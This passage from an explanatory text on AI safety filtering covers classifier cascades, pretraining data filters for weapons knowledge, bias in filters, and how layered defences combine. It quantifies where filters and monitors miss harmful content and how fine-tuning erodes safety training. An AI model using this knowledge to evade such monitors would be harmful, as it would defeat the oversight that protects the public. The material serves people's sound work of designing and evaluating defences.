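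For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that look for signs in the activations that the model is about to produce harmful content. When one of them flags an answer, the system pauses it while a separate check runs, then blocks it or lets it continue. A false alarm makes the user wait briefly and uses computing time, so the threshold can't be quite as loose as for a screen that users don't notice.

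In OpenAI's offline tests, the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. An outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured GPT-6 Astra together with its safeguards:

| System, with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

The newer system caught more harmful requests but also refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. If 1% of comparable requests were harmful, it would mistakenly refuse about 22 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught, and precision would fall from about 40% to 15%. For biological weapons, a developer might well accept that tradeoff. The results can't be credited to the cascade alone, because they include the model's own refusals, and SecureBio also counted evasive answers as refusals.

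### Choosing the thresholds together

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe setting the first stage's threshold to meet a target for that stage alone. Another combination of thresholds may use less compute, because changing the first threshold changes both how many items reach the next stage and how difficult they are. In *CascadeFilter*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) choose the thresholds together. Their method is designed for searching large document collections, for example to find customer reviews that mention a billing problem, but it would apply equally to finding harmful documents.

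Their cascade has three stages. A small language model first judges a short extract from each document. If its confidence is below a first threshold, it judges the whole document, and if its confidence is then below a second threshold, a large model decides. The large model is called the oracle, although it can be wrong. The expected cost per document is

c₁ + e₁c₂ + e₂c₃

where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of documents that reach the second and third stages. In the paper's illustration, the stages cost 1, 3 and 20 units, so a document costs 1, 4 or 24 units depending on where it stops.

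Each stage here can make a final decision that a document is harmful or harmless if it is confident enough, whereas a simple screen can only pass a document or escalate it. The first stage's recall therefore doesn't cap the final recall in the same way, because the system can still escalate a harmful document that the first stage judged harmless with low confidence. If a stage is confident but wrong, no later stage checks the document. *Deep Ignorance* uses the simpler kind of cascade on training data, with a blocklist that selects documents for a classifier to examine.

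Lowering the first threshold lets the small model settle more documents cheaply, but also accepts more of its mistakes. To keep total errors within a limit, the developer may have to raise the second threshold, which sends more documents to the expensive oracle. Whether the change saves money depends on which documents move. He et al. therefore evaluate pairs of thresholds and choose the cheapest pair that passes a statistical test of the whole cascade's error.

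With the first threshold fixed, raising the second sends more documents to the oracle, so disagreement with the oracle can only fall or stay the same. The search can therefore start at the strictest second threshold and stop at the first failure, as in Learn then Test. Raising the first threshold can increase disagreement, because it moves some documents from the extract to the full text, and the small model may classify a document correctly from the extract but wrongly from the full text. The method therefore repeats the search for each candidate first threshold and adjusts for the extra chance that a bad pair of thresholds passes by luck. If no pair passes, the oracle classifies every document.

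Across 13 test settings on six datasets, the method had the highest accuracy in 12 and the highest average F1 across classes in 12. But He and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers only agreement with the oracle. If the oracle is wrong on 3% of documents, the cascade's true accuracy could be up to three percentage points lower than the guaranteed agreement.

Overall agreement is the wrong thing to guarantee for a safety filter, because it has the same weakness as accuracy. If the oracle flags 0.1% of documents, a cascade that never flags anything would meet a 99% agreement target. To ensure that the cascade misses at most a tenth of the documents the oracle flags, the developer would have to require 99.99% agreement. By the 3/n approximation, confirming that would require the oracle to label about 30,000 randomly chosen documents and the cascade to agree on every one.

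A developer could keep the joint search and replace the error limit with a limit on misses among the documents the oracle flags. He and colleagues mention an earlier system, BARGAIN, with versions that guarantee precision or recall instead of accuracy. Such a guarantee would need a sample with enough harmful documents. The method also requires recalibration for each new collection, so it suits a fixed body of training data better than live traffic.

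## Filtering harmful material out of training data

Developers can also run filters, including cascades, on documents before a model learns from them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from hundreds of millions of documents, mostly web pages. Developers who remove documents about weapons at this stage hope the model never acquires that knowledge, so that no later request can draw it out.

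### What each error costs

In a deployed system, a false positive blocks one user's request, and a false negative lets one harmful exchange through. In pretraining, a false positive removes a harmless document, and the model loses only what that document would have taught it that the remaining ones don't. A false negative leaves a harmful document in, and every user of the finished model may then have access to what the model learned from it.

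The developer can't correct either error for one user later, because all users share the same model. A developer can change the filter threshold on a chat service overnight, but changing the threshold for training data means training the model again. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, one training run took about five days on 128 GPUs, and the largest commercial models take far longer. If the developer has published the model's weights, it also can't withdraw the copies.

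Each harmful exchange that a filter blocks means one fewer harmful answer, but removing a document from training data may not stop the model from learning a fact in it, because other documents may contain the same fact. Suppose a filter has a recall of 98% and misses each document independently of the others. If a fact appears in 5 documents, the filter removes every copy about 90% of the time, but if it appears in 100 documents, only about 13% of the time. At a recall of 90%, those figures fall to 59% and almost zero.

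Harmless knowledge can survive some mistaken filtering because it is repeated across many documents. A model trained without 5% of the documents about football will still learn the rules. Subjects close to the filter's target, such as virology, are at risk because the filter might remove most of the useful text about them.

### A blocklist and a classifier for biology

*Deep Ignorance* tests whether filtering can keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. The researchers trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in an "annealing" phase with a higher share of scientific papers and instructions.

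Their screen is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidate terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics, then checked whether each term was relevant on its own. The researchers kept a term only if papers on the target topics accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. A document with two or more of these terms goes to a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model. This classifier scores a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This OR rule makes the classifier more likely to flag a long document by mistake than a short one.

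The main experiments compare two filters. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes everything it flags, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter treats pretraining documents the same way but runs the classifier on the annealing documents and removes 4.96% of them. The researchers replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the mix about the same.

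The classifier's threshold was only 0.0105. If its scores were calibrated, that would be the right threshold for someone who considered a miss about 94 times as bad as a false positive. With the threshold at 0.5, the two-stage filter removed 2.02% of annealing documents, so more than half of what the weak filter removed had scores between 0.0105 and 0.5.

Filtering all the data with both stages added only 0.83% to the computation used for training, and the weak filter added 0.61%. Most of the 0.83% was used to generate labels and example documents with larger models, while running the classifier took only about 0.25%. If the blocklist had not screened the documents first, the classifier would have taken close to 3%, assuming the documents it scored were of typical length.

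### What the blocklist's test results mean

*Deep Ignorance* gives precision and recall on two test sets for the blocklist but not for the classifier. One set consists of scientific papers and versions of them rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The other adds web documents that Llama 3.3 70B labelled. The false positive rates below follow from the reported precision and recall and the number of documents in each class.

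| Test set | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 58.3% | 98.0% | 53% |
| The same, plus web documents | 44.0% | 98.2% | 69% |

The web documents came from a sample that the blocklist had already flagged, so it was almost certain to flag them again. Essentially all of the roughly 6,600 additional harmless documents became false positives, and essentially all of the roughly 1,000 additional harmful ones became true positives. These documents were useful for training the classifier, which only has to judge what the blocklist escalates, but they can't show how many harmful web pages the blocklist misses. The 98% recall applies to papers much like those the blocklist terms came from.

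The false positive rates from the tests don't carry over to the training data. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, so its false positive rate there can't be much higher than 8.4%, compared with 53% or 69% in the tests. Most web pages have nothing to do with biology, while the harmless test documents included thousands of biology papers.

Precision on the training data is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many documents contain the target knowledge. As a rough guide, the two-stage filter, at a threshold of 0.5, removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. If those were approximately the harmful ones, the strong filter's precision was about 11%.

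The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have high false positive rates, and their published examples support this. Random samples of the documents the weak filter removed include an article about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. There was little reason to remove these documents, but the model could probably learn the same things from others.

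### Judging a filter by the model it produces

Labelling enough of the training data to measure recall directly would have been very difficult, so the researchers tested the finished models instead. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. If a filtered model does little better than chance, the filter must have caught most of the documents that mattered.

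The original questions were a poor test of knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Three other language models answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the four options. The researchers removed those questions for one version of the test. For a second version, the "cloze" test, they showed the model each option separately and measured how probable the model found it as a continuation of the question. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

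The appendix compares every combination of the blocklist alone and the two-stage filter. The knowledge score in the next table is the average of the two tests, and the general score is the average of four ordinary benchmarks.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazardous knowledge | Share of above-chance score removed | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | – | 56.1% |
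| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 67% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 30.4% | 63% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 30.5% | 62% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 31.0% | 59% | 56.2% |

Using the blocklist alone throughout removed more hazardous knowledge than the other three filtering setups, and it lowered the general score by only half a point. But the four filtered models' hazardous knowledge scores differ by about one point, and chance variation in the questions could produce a difference of roughly that size. The comparison is strong evidence that filtering works, but it gives little evidence about which filter works best.

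The general scores need similar caution. Three of the filtered models appear better than the unfiltered one, mostly because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Scores on that benchmark also rose by 8 to 10 points after brief extra training on multiple-choice questions, so they seem unstable. On the other three benchmarks, the blocklist alone lowered scores by about 0.8 points, while using the two-stage filter for annealing caused no measurable drop. This is what one would expect if the classifier was keeping useful documents that the blocklist alone would remove.

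How much knowledge the filters appear to remove also depends on the test. With the blocklist alone, the model scored 24.4% on the cloze test, about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice test it scored 35.4%, so filtering had removed only 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The remaining advantage could come from knowledge in documents that the filter missed, or from skill at eliminating implausible options.

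A model that lacks hazardous knowledge is also harder to make dangerous than one trained to withhold it. The researchers fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the target topics, over 10,000 steps, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. In earlier work, a few hundred steps or fewer were enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that someone puts in its prompt, so a developer would use it alongside other safeguards.

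### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tried the same approach on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built six kinds of classifier and compared most of them by F1. They had no labelled documents, so they generated harmless ones by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and harmful ones by having a version of the same model without safety training answer questions from the WMDP benchmark.

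Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about harmful content, had the highest F1, at 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model at scale. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

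At a threshold of 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a reduction of one third. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. The estimate may slightly overstate the reduction, because Chen and colleagues selected this threshold from several they had tested.

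They varied the threshold to see how much harmless capability would be lost with each reduction in harmful knowledge. Over the range they tested, filtering didn't appear to hurt general knowledge, prose, code, or chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were noisy, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. In their comparison of filters, chemistry and biology were the subjects most at risk from overly aggressive filtering, as expected given how close they are to the harmful material.

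The reduction of one third is half the size of the reduction in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments differ in their models, data, questions and range of weapons. The thresholds of 0.0105 for one classifier and 0.939 for the other don't show which filter removes more, because neither set of scores is known to be calibrated.

### What F1 leaves out

In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues also tested a two-step filter that added the prompted Sonnet classifier, which had the highest F1, to the small model. This combination gave a worse trade-off than the small model alone and slightly increased harmful knowledge compared with no filtering.

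As in any cascade, a second step that can only clear documents lowers recall, so some loss was to be expected. That loss wouldn't explain an increase over the unfiltered model, but the increase may just be noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may be hard to convey in a prompt, and that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. For example, Claude's answer to an exam question is tidy and covers one subject, while a web page may have two relevant paragraphs in the middle of a long forum discussion.

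A filter's precision also falls when harmful documents are rare. If an F1 of 0.94 came from a precision and recall of 0.94 each on a balanced test set, the false positive rate would be 6%. With one harmful training document in 1,000, the filter would remove about 6% of all documents, and only 1.5% of those removed would be harmful. The threshold used for training data can be much stricter than the one behind the F1 score, but then the score no longer applies to the filter in use.

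F1 also counts every document equally. Missing a hundred news stories about a chemical attack may not make the model any more dangerous, but missing a single detailed protocol may make it much more so. Developers would therefore want to weight recall by how much dangerous knowledge each document adds, but nobody has labels for that.

Chen and colleagues checked some of the flagged documents by hand and found that they matched the intended target, which supports the filter's precision but not its recall. Adding a list of names associated with these weapons under the OR rule did not consistently improve the filter. This suggests the classifier already caught most of the documents the list would have added.

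Testing the trained model avoids these problems, but every filter needs a separate training run, so a developer can compare only a few. The result also depends on which questions are used. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model trained with the strong filter scored lower than the one trained with the weak filter on the full WMDP-Bio set (39.9% against 41.2%), which suggested that the strong filter removed more knowledge. Without the guessable questions, it scored higher (34.7% against 33.9%). A sensible plan would be to use labelled documents from the real training data to narrow down the candidate filters, then pretrain small models on data filtered by the best few.

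### Taking the higher of two scores

Some developers want to remove toxic or otherwise unsuitable text in general rather than a particular body of knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) with a prompted language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier, gte-base. To raise recall, they gave each document the higher of the two scores, which acts as an OR rule.

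The table shows how the filters performed on documents scored by GPT-4o-mini. The first recall column counts any document scored 1 or more as harmful, which includes mild profanity. The second counts only those scored 3 or more. F1 here is an average over the six score levels, so it measures how well a filter predicts the exact score.

| Filter | Recall, score 1 or more | Recall, score 3 or more | F1 over six levels |
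|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 0.03 | 0.09 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.10 | 0.26 | – |
| gte-base | 0.775 | 0.682 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.894 | 0.523 | 0.35 |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.36 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.921 | 0.523 | 0.39 |

Combining the two filters, a prompted language model and a small classifier, cut the share of harmful documents missed from 10.6%, for Qwen alone, to 4.6%. If their misses had been independent, it would have fallen to 2.4%. The formula for overlapping misses gives a correlation of about 0.18. For documents scored 3 or more, the correlation is about 0.43, and the combined recall is 0.75 rather than the 0.85 expected if misses were independent. The filters work quite differently, but they shared a scoring guide, which may be why they missed many of the same serious cases.

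The combined filter has a lower F1 than gte-base alone, which Maini and colleagues accepted because they cared most about keeping harmful text out of the safe set. Taking the maximum also labelled more safe documents as unsafe. Some of the language models they tested made strange mistakes of this kind. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about sunglasses that adjust to sunlight, citing self-harm and radiation.

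Maini and colleagues also trained the small classifiers to favor recall. Because most web documents score 0, they gave errors on unsafe documents extra weight, by a factor of 100 for the larger classifiers. A higher weight raises recall and lowers overall F1, so it works much like a lower threshold.

The two existing filters did very badly. The profanity checker, which developers had used on the Pile, a well-known training set, found only 3% of the documents that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or more, and 9% of those scored 3 or more. It missed so many partly because the scoring guide also penalises things like unqualified financial advice, which a profanity checker isn't designed to flag.

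### Rewriting flagged documents

Maini and colleagues turned flagged documents into new training data rather than only deleting them. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite documents scored 1 to 3 as educational text, such as a conversation in which a parent explains a photograph of a lynching. For documents scored 4 or 5, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned the dialogues into short moral lessons.

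False positives do less harm when flagged documents are rewritten rather than removed. A harmless history page flagged by mistake still reaches the model being trained, with its facts largely intact and some unnecessary warnings added. A developer can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging. The rewriting model may still leave out important details, as it often did with early versions of its instructions.

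To compare these methods, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave each the usual safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
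| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Filtering alone appears to have made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The difference is only five points, on one small model, so the experiment would be worth repeating before anyone relies on the result. The later gains in safety are larger and come from text the researchers added.

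This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering worked well. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered one was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. It proposes that how well filtering works depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing them can remove the knowledge. A tendency to be rude or to comply with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere.

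The explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, since the studies also differ in model size, training and tests. Results from adding documents are consistent with it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the training mix improves a model's alignment, and that this doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the mix for alignment. *Deep Ignorance* reports that adding documents with false information about the hazardous biology gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often increased the model's score on the hazardous questions.

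Rewriting is also poorly suited to weapons knowledge. It is meant to change how a document presents facts while preserving the facts, and a laboratory protocol is dangerous because of the facts it contains.

### Whose mentions the filters remove

Training data filters may produce more false positives for some groups than for others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven published filters to samples of web text and counted the mentions of named people each one removed. It grouped the people by gender and by whether their background was Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial category also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

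| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity checker | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
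| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful language, and under each one a group of women loses the largest share of its mentions. The profanity checker removes about four times as large a share of the mentions of Western women as of Western men. But the effect on the whole collection is small. The Shutterstock list, the harm filter that removes the most, lowers women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to about 21.2%.

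Some of the gap reflects the sexual content that the filters were meant to find, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed. Without labels for individual sentences, the study can't separate correct removals from false positives. But some mistakes are obvious, since "married to" was among the five Hatebase terms that matched most often.

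The filters also often flagged different sentences. The profanity checker flagged 2,155 sentences and the FastText classifier 2,649, but the profanity checker flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText did. An OR rule would flag about 3,900 sentences and an AND rule about 950. A developer would need to label some of the sentences that only one filter flagged to know whether the extra flags were worth having.

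The last two filters keep text that resembles a source considered high-quality. The results suggest that they are poor at removing harmful text, though developers sometimes expect them to do this as well. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of all sentences but under 10% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText version removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. In both cases, deleting the same number of sentences at random would have had higher recall.

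Outsiders can rarely check how the training data for commercial models was filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only vaguely, if at all. *Deep Ignorance* reports that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

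### Removing less than a whole document

Much of the useful text lost to false positives is lost because filters keep or remove whole documents. A developer could instead have the filter label individual tokens. The document stays in the training data, but the training loss excludes the flagged tokens, so the model processes them as context without learning to predict them. If a 2,000-token review article has one hazardous passage of 100 tokens, the model can still learn from the other 1,900.

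Harmful material is harder to filter by token than by document. If one document in 1,000 is harmful and 5% of its tokens are hazardous, only one token in 20,000 is hazardous, so precision will be low unless the false positive rate is tiny. Low precision is easier to accept, though, because each false positive removes far less text. Recall is probably the greater difficulty, because a procedure may be hazardous even when no single word in it is, and the tokens left in place may be enough to reconstruct what the filter removed.

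Developers can also confine hazardous knowledge to parameters that they can later remove. During training, flagged text changes only a reserved set of parameters, and the remaining text trains the rest of the model. The developer deletes the reserved set before release, or keeps it in a separate version for vetted users. Keeping it would make false positives partly reversible, because that version would still contain knowledge from wrongly flagged documents. The rest of the model could still learn from harmful documents that the filter missed, so success would depend on how much it learned from them.

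A provider that keeps its model's weights private has a simpler option, because a filtered model can still use hazardous text in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* points out that such a provider could connect the model to a database of the removed documents for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and give everyone else the model without the database.

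## How layers of defence add up

Developers who filter training data still need safeguards on the deployed model. In a layered defence, a harmful request succeeds only if every layer fails to stop it. A new layer helps less if it fails on the same requests as the others. Each layer also stops some harmless requests, so adding layers blocks more of them.

### One request, five layers

Suppose someone asks the invented service for help with a biological weapon. Five layers could keep that person from getting a useful answer:

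1. The developer filtered the training data, so the model may not know enough to help.
2. The request filter may block the request before it reaches the model.
3. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to.
4. The answer filter may stop the answer partway through.
5. Account-level review, which looks at a user's activity over days or weeks, may lead the developer to suspend the account.

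Account-level review usually comes too late to stop a first answer, but it can stop later ones. The next table uses invented figures to show what happens to 1,000 harmful requests as they pass through the layers.

| Layer | Share it would stop if it were the only layer | Share it stops of requests that get past earlier layers | Requests left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 40% | 600 |
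| Request filter | 80% | 75% | 150 |
| Model's own refusal | 70% | 40% | 90 |
| Answer filter | 80% | 50% | 45 |
| Account-level review | 50% | 33% | 30 |

If the layers failed independently, about 4 in 1,000 requests would succeed (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, using the miss rates from the first column). The table shows 30. The later layers do worse than they would alone because they receive only the requests that appeared harmless in the earlier checks.

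The share of harmful requests that succeed is always

m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄ × m₅

as long as each m is a layer's miss rate on the requests that every earlier layer missed. A developer who instead multiplies miss rates from separate tests of each layer is assuming independence, and the result will usually be too optimistic.

### Dividing a false positive budget

A harmless request gets an answer only if every layer lets it through. Five independent layers with a false positive rate of 0.5% each let through 0.995⁵ of harmless requests, or 97.5%, so together they block about 2.5%. On the million exchanges, that would be nearly 25,000 mistaken refusals. (Filtering training data doesn't block requests, so its mistakes show up as poorer answers. With only the other four layers, the figure would be 2.0%.)

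As with any OR rule, the total false alarm rate is lower when layers flag the same harmless requests, but it is never below the highest rate of any single layer. The total can also be much higher than separate tests suggest if those tests used easier requests. This happened with the stack of seven safeguards that refused 83% of Alotaibi and Ahmed's harmless test prompts.

Small false positive rates also add up for each user. If errors are independent across requests, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one mistaken refusal at a rate of 0.5%, and a 92% chance at 2.5%.

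A developer should set a false positive limit for the whole system and then divide it among the layers. Suppose a request filter and an answer filter err independently and have a combined limit of 0.5%. Each filter misses less harmful content as its share of the limit grows.

| Request filter's false positive rate | Request filter's misses | Answer filter's false positive rate | Answer filter's misses | Missed by both |
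|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 0.4% | 8% | 3.2% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 0.3% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 0.3% | 25% | 0.2% | 15% | 3.8% |
| 0.4% | 22% | 0.1% | 30% | 6.6% |

To find the best split without listing every option, the developer can start both filters at 0.1%, where 12% of harm gets past both, and allocate the rest of the budget in steps of 0.1 points. Because the miss rates multiply, each step should go to the filter whose misses it cuts by the larger proportion. The answer filter gets the first two steps, which cut its misses by half and then by a third. A third step would cut them by only a fifth, but it would cut the request filter's misses by a quarter, so the request filter gets the last step.

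In general, if m(f) is a layer's miss rate at false positive rate f, the best split of false positives between layers makes −m′(f)/m(f), the proportional fall in misses per unit of false positives, equal for every layer that stays on. If a layer's value is below that of the others even at its lowest false positive rate, the developer should switch it off and give its share of false positives to the rest.

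The errors of real layers overlap, so for each step the developer should count the harmful requests it would stop that every other layer misses. The search for a good split works the same way, but it requires testing the whole system.

### An end-to-end test with Jev

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, ran such a test. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement the developer specifies, such as whether a request is harmful. They used it to protect Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, in three configurations:

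- The model alone.
- A request filter that blocked a prompt if Jev's score was at or above a threshold, at first 0.50.
- A tiered system that blocked prompts scored 0.90 or higher and let those below 0.30 through. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev then scored the answer, blocking it at 0.50 or above.

The test had 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that often sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved the model's answer to every prompt, as well as Jev's scores for every prompt and every answer that wasn't a refusal. They could then test any combination of thresholds without running the models again. Developers could do the same by logging every layer's score in tests, even when an earlier layer has blocked the request.

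| Configuration | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 527 | 3 | 0 |
| Request filter at 0.50 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Request filter at 0.765 | 33 | 10 | 0 |
| Request filter at 0.90 | 47 | 4 | 0 |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 40 | 10 | 79 |
| Tiered, retuned | 27 | 10 | 28 |

The row for 0.90 is the original tiered system with its answer review switched off. Adding the review stopped 7 more harmful prompts but caused 6 more mistaken refusals. Lowering the request filter's threshold from 0.90 to 0.765 instead stopped 14 more harmful prompts and also caused 6 more mistaken refusals, so it was the better choice for the same number of added false positives.

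The answer review did little to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It blocked answers to 7 of the 36 harmful prompts that reached it (19%) and 6 of the 43 harmless ones (14%). One possible reason is that Jev scored each answer without the request, whereas Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the two together. Some of the answers to harmful prompts may also have been harmless, in which case letting them through was correct. The study measured whether the user got an answer, not whether the answer was dangerous. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe.

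With all three thresholds retuned together, the tiered system answered 27 harmful prompts, compared with 33 for the single filter at the same number of mistaken refusals. But the researchers chose those thresholds on the same 970 prompts used to test the systems. They also chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of harmless prompts to be refused, and tested on the rest. The tiered policy chosen this way used no answer review. On the held-out prompts, both systems answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of harmless ones, above the 10% limit. The held-out set had only about 100 harmless prompts, so chance could explain the excess.

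The study also shows why the best threshold for a filter may not be the best for the system. When classifying prompts, Jev had its highest F1, 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60. For the request filter and model together, the researchers averaged the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, and this average was highest, at 0.948, with a threshold of 0.74. Cognetti and Krishnamachari warn that the threshold with the best F1 need not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of mistaken refusals.

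Two differences probably pushed the second threshold higher. The model refused 193 of the harmful prompts on its own, so the request filter could miss those without lowering the system's score. The averaged score also gives the 250 harmless prompts as much weight as the 720 harmful ones, so each mistaken refusal lowers the score more.

Neither threshold would necessarily suit real traffic. Harmful prompts make up 74% of the test, so a filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of 0.85. At the 0.50 threshold, Jev's recall was 97% and its false positive rate was 9.6%. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, its precision would be about 1% at those rates, although ordinary requests would probably trigger fewer false positives than the test's deliberately difficult harmless prompts.

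The results also depended on the choice of harmful prompts. Of the 720, 520 came from AdvBench, a collection of blunt requests. Jev gave these an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold would have looked safe in a test on AdvBench alone. With the request filter at 0.50, the model answered only 2 of the AdvBench prompts, compared with 15 of the 200 from XSTest.

### Automatic search and the choice of judge

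Each added layer multiplies the number of possible settings, so developers may want to search them automatically. Abdulkadir (2025) tried this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, and the answer filter had three modes, which gave 48 combinations. Abdulkadir tested each combination on 50 requests for malware, 50 prompts designed to get around safeguards and 50 harmless prompts.

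Optuna, a standard optimisation tool, then tried 24 combinations on 10 prompts of each kind, and the best five went through the full test. These five did about as well as the best of the 48, and the search took an eighth of the time. The paper also reports needing roughly a tenth as many evaluations, but that figure leaves out the full test of the best five. With that test included, the search used 1,470 evaluations instead of 7,200, or about a fifth.

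The results are too noisy to show which settings are best. One filter mode lowered the success rate of malware requests from 48% to 38%, a difference of 5 prompts out of 50. The 95% confidence interval for the 48% rate is about 35% to 61%. In the fast search, a single prompt changed a rate by 10 percentage points.

The names of the filter modes are also misleading. "Strict" replaced answers with a harm score of at least 0.8, while "mild" replaced those with a score of at least 0.5, so on identical answers "mild" would block at least as many as "strict". Yet without safety instructions, malware requests succeeded 44% of the time under "mild" and 38% under "strict", probably because the model's answers vary from run to run.

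A more serious problem is that the same classifier served as both filter and judge. If it doesn't recognise some kind of malware, the filter lets the malware through and the test counts the answer as safe. Changing the settings or adding more prompts can't reveal that error. Abdulkadir acknowledges this and recommends a separate judge or human evaluation.

Using the same classifier as both filter and judge also hid mistaken refusals. With no filter and no safety instructions, the classifier judged 42% of the answers to harmless prompts to be harmful, and most of these were probably false alarms. If the "mild" filter used the usual cutoff of 0.5, it would have replaced about that many answers with refusals. But the study did not directly measure how many harmless prompts were refused, and it counted the filter's reduction of the 42% rate to 22% as an improvement. An automatic search that optimises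 such a score can choose settings that turn away many harmless users.

### Traffic that no filter examines

A filter's recall applies only to the traffic it examines. If a filter has a recall of 0.95 but runs on 90% of traffic, its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, assuming harm is equally common in the other 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, it misses 45 of the 900 it examines and all 100 of the others. Running the same filter on all traffic would raise overall recall to 0.95, while a perfect filter that still ran on 90% of traffic would raise it only to 0.90. If half of the harmful exchanges were in the unexamined 10%, the original filter's overall recall would be 0.475.

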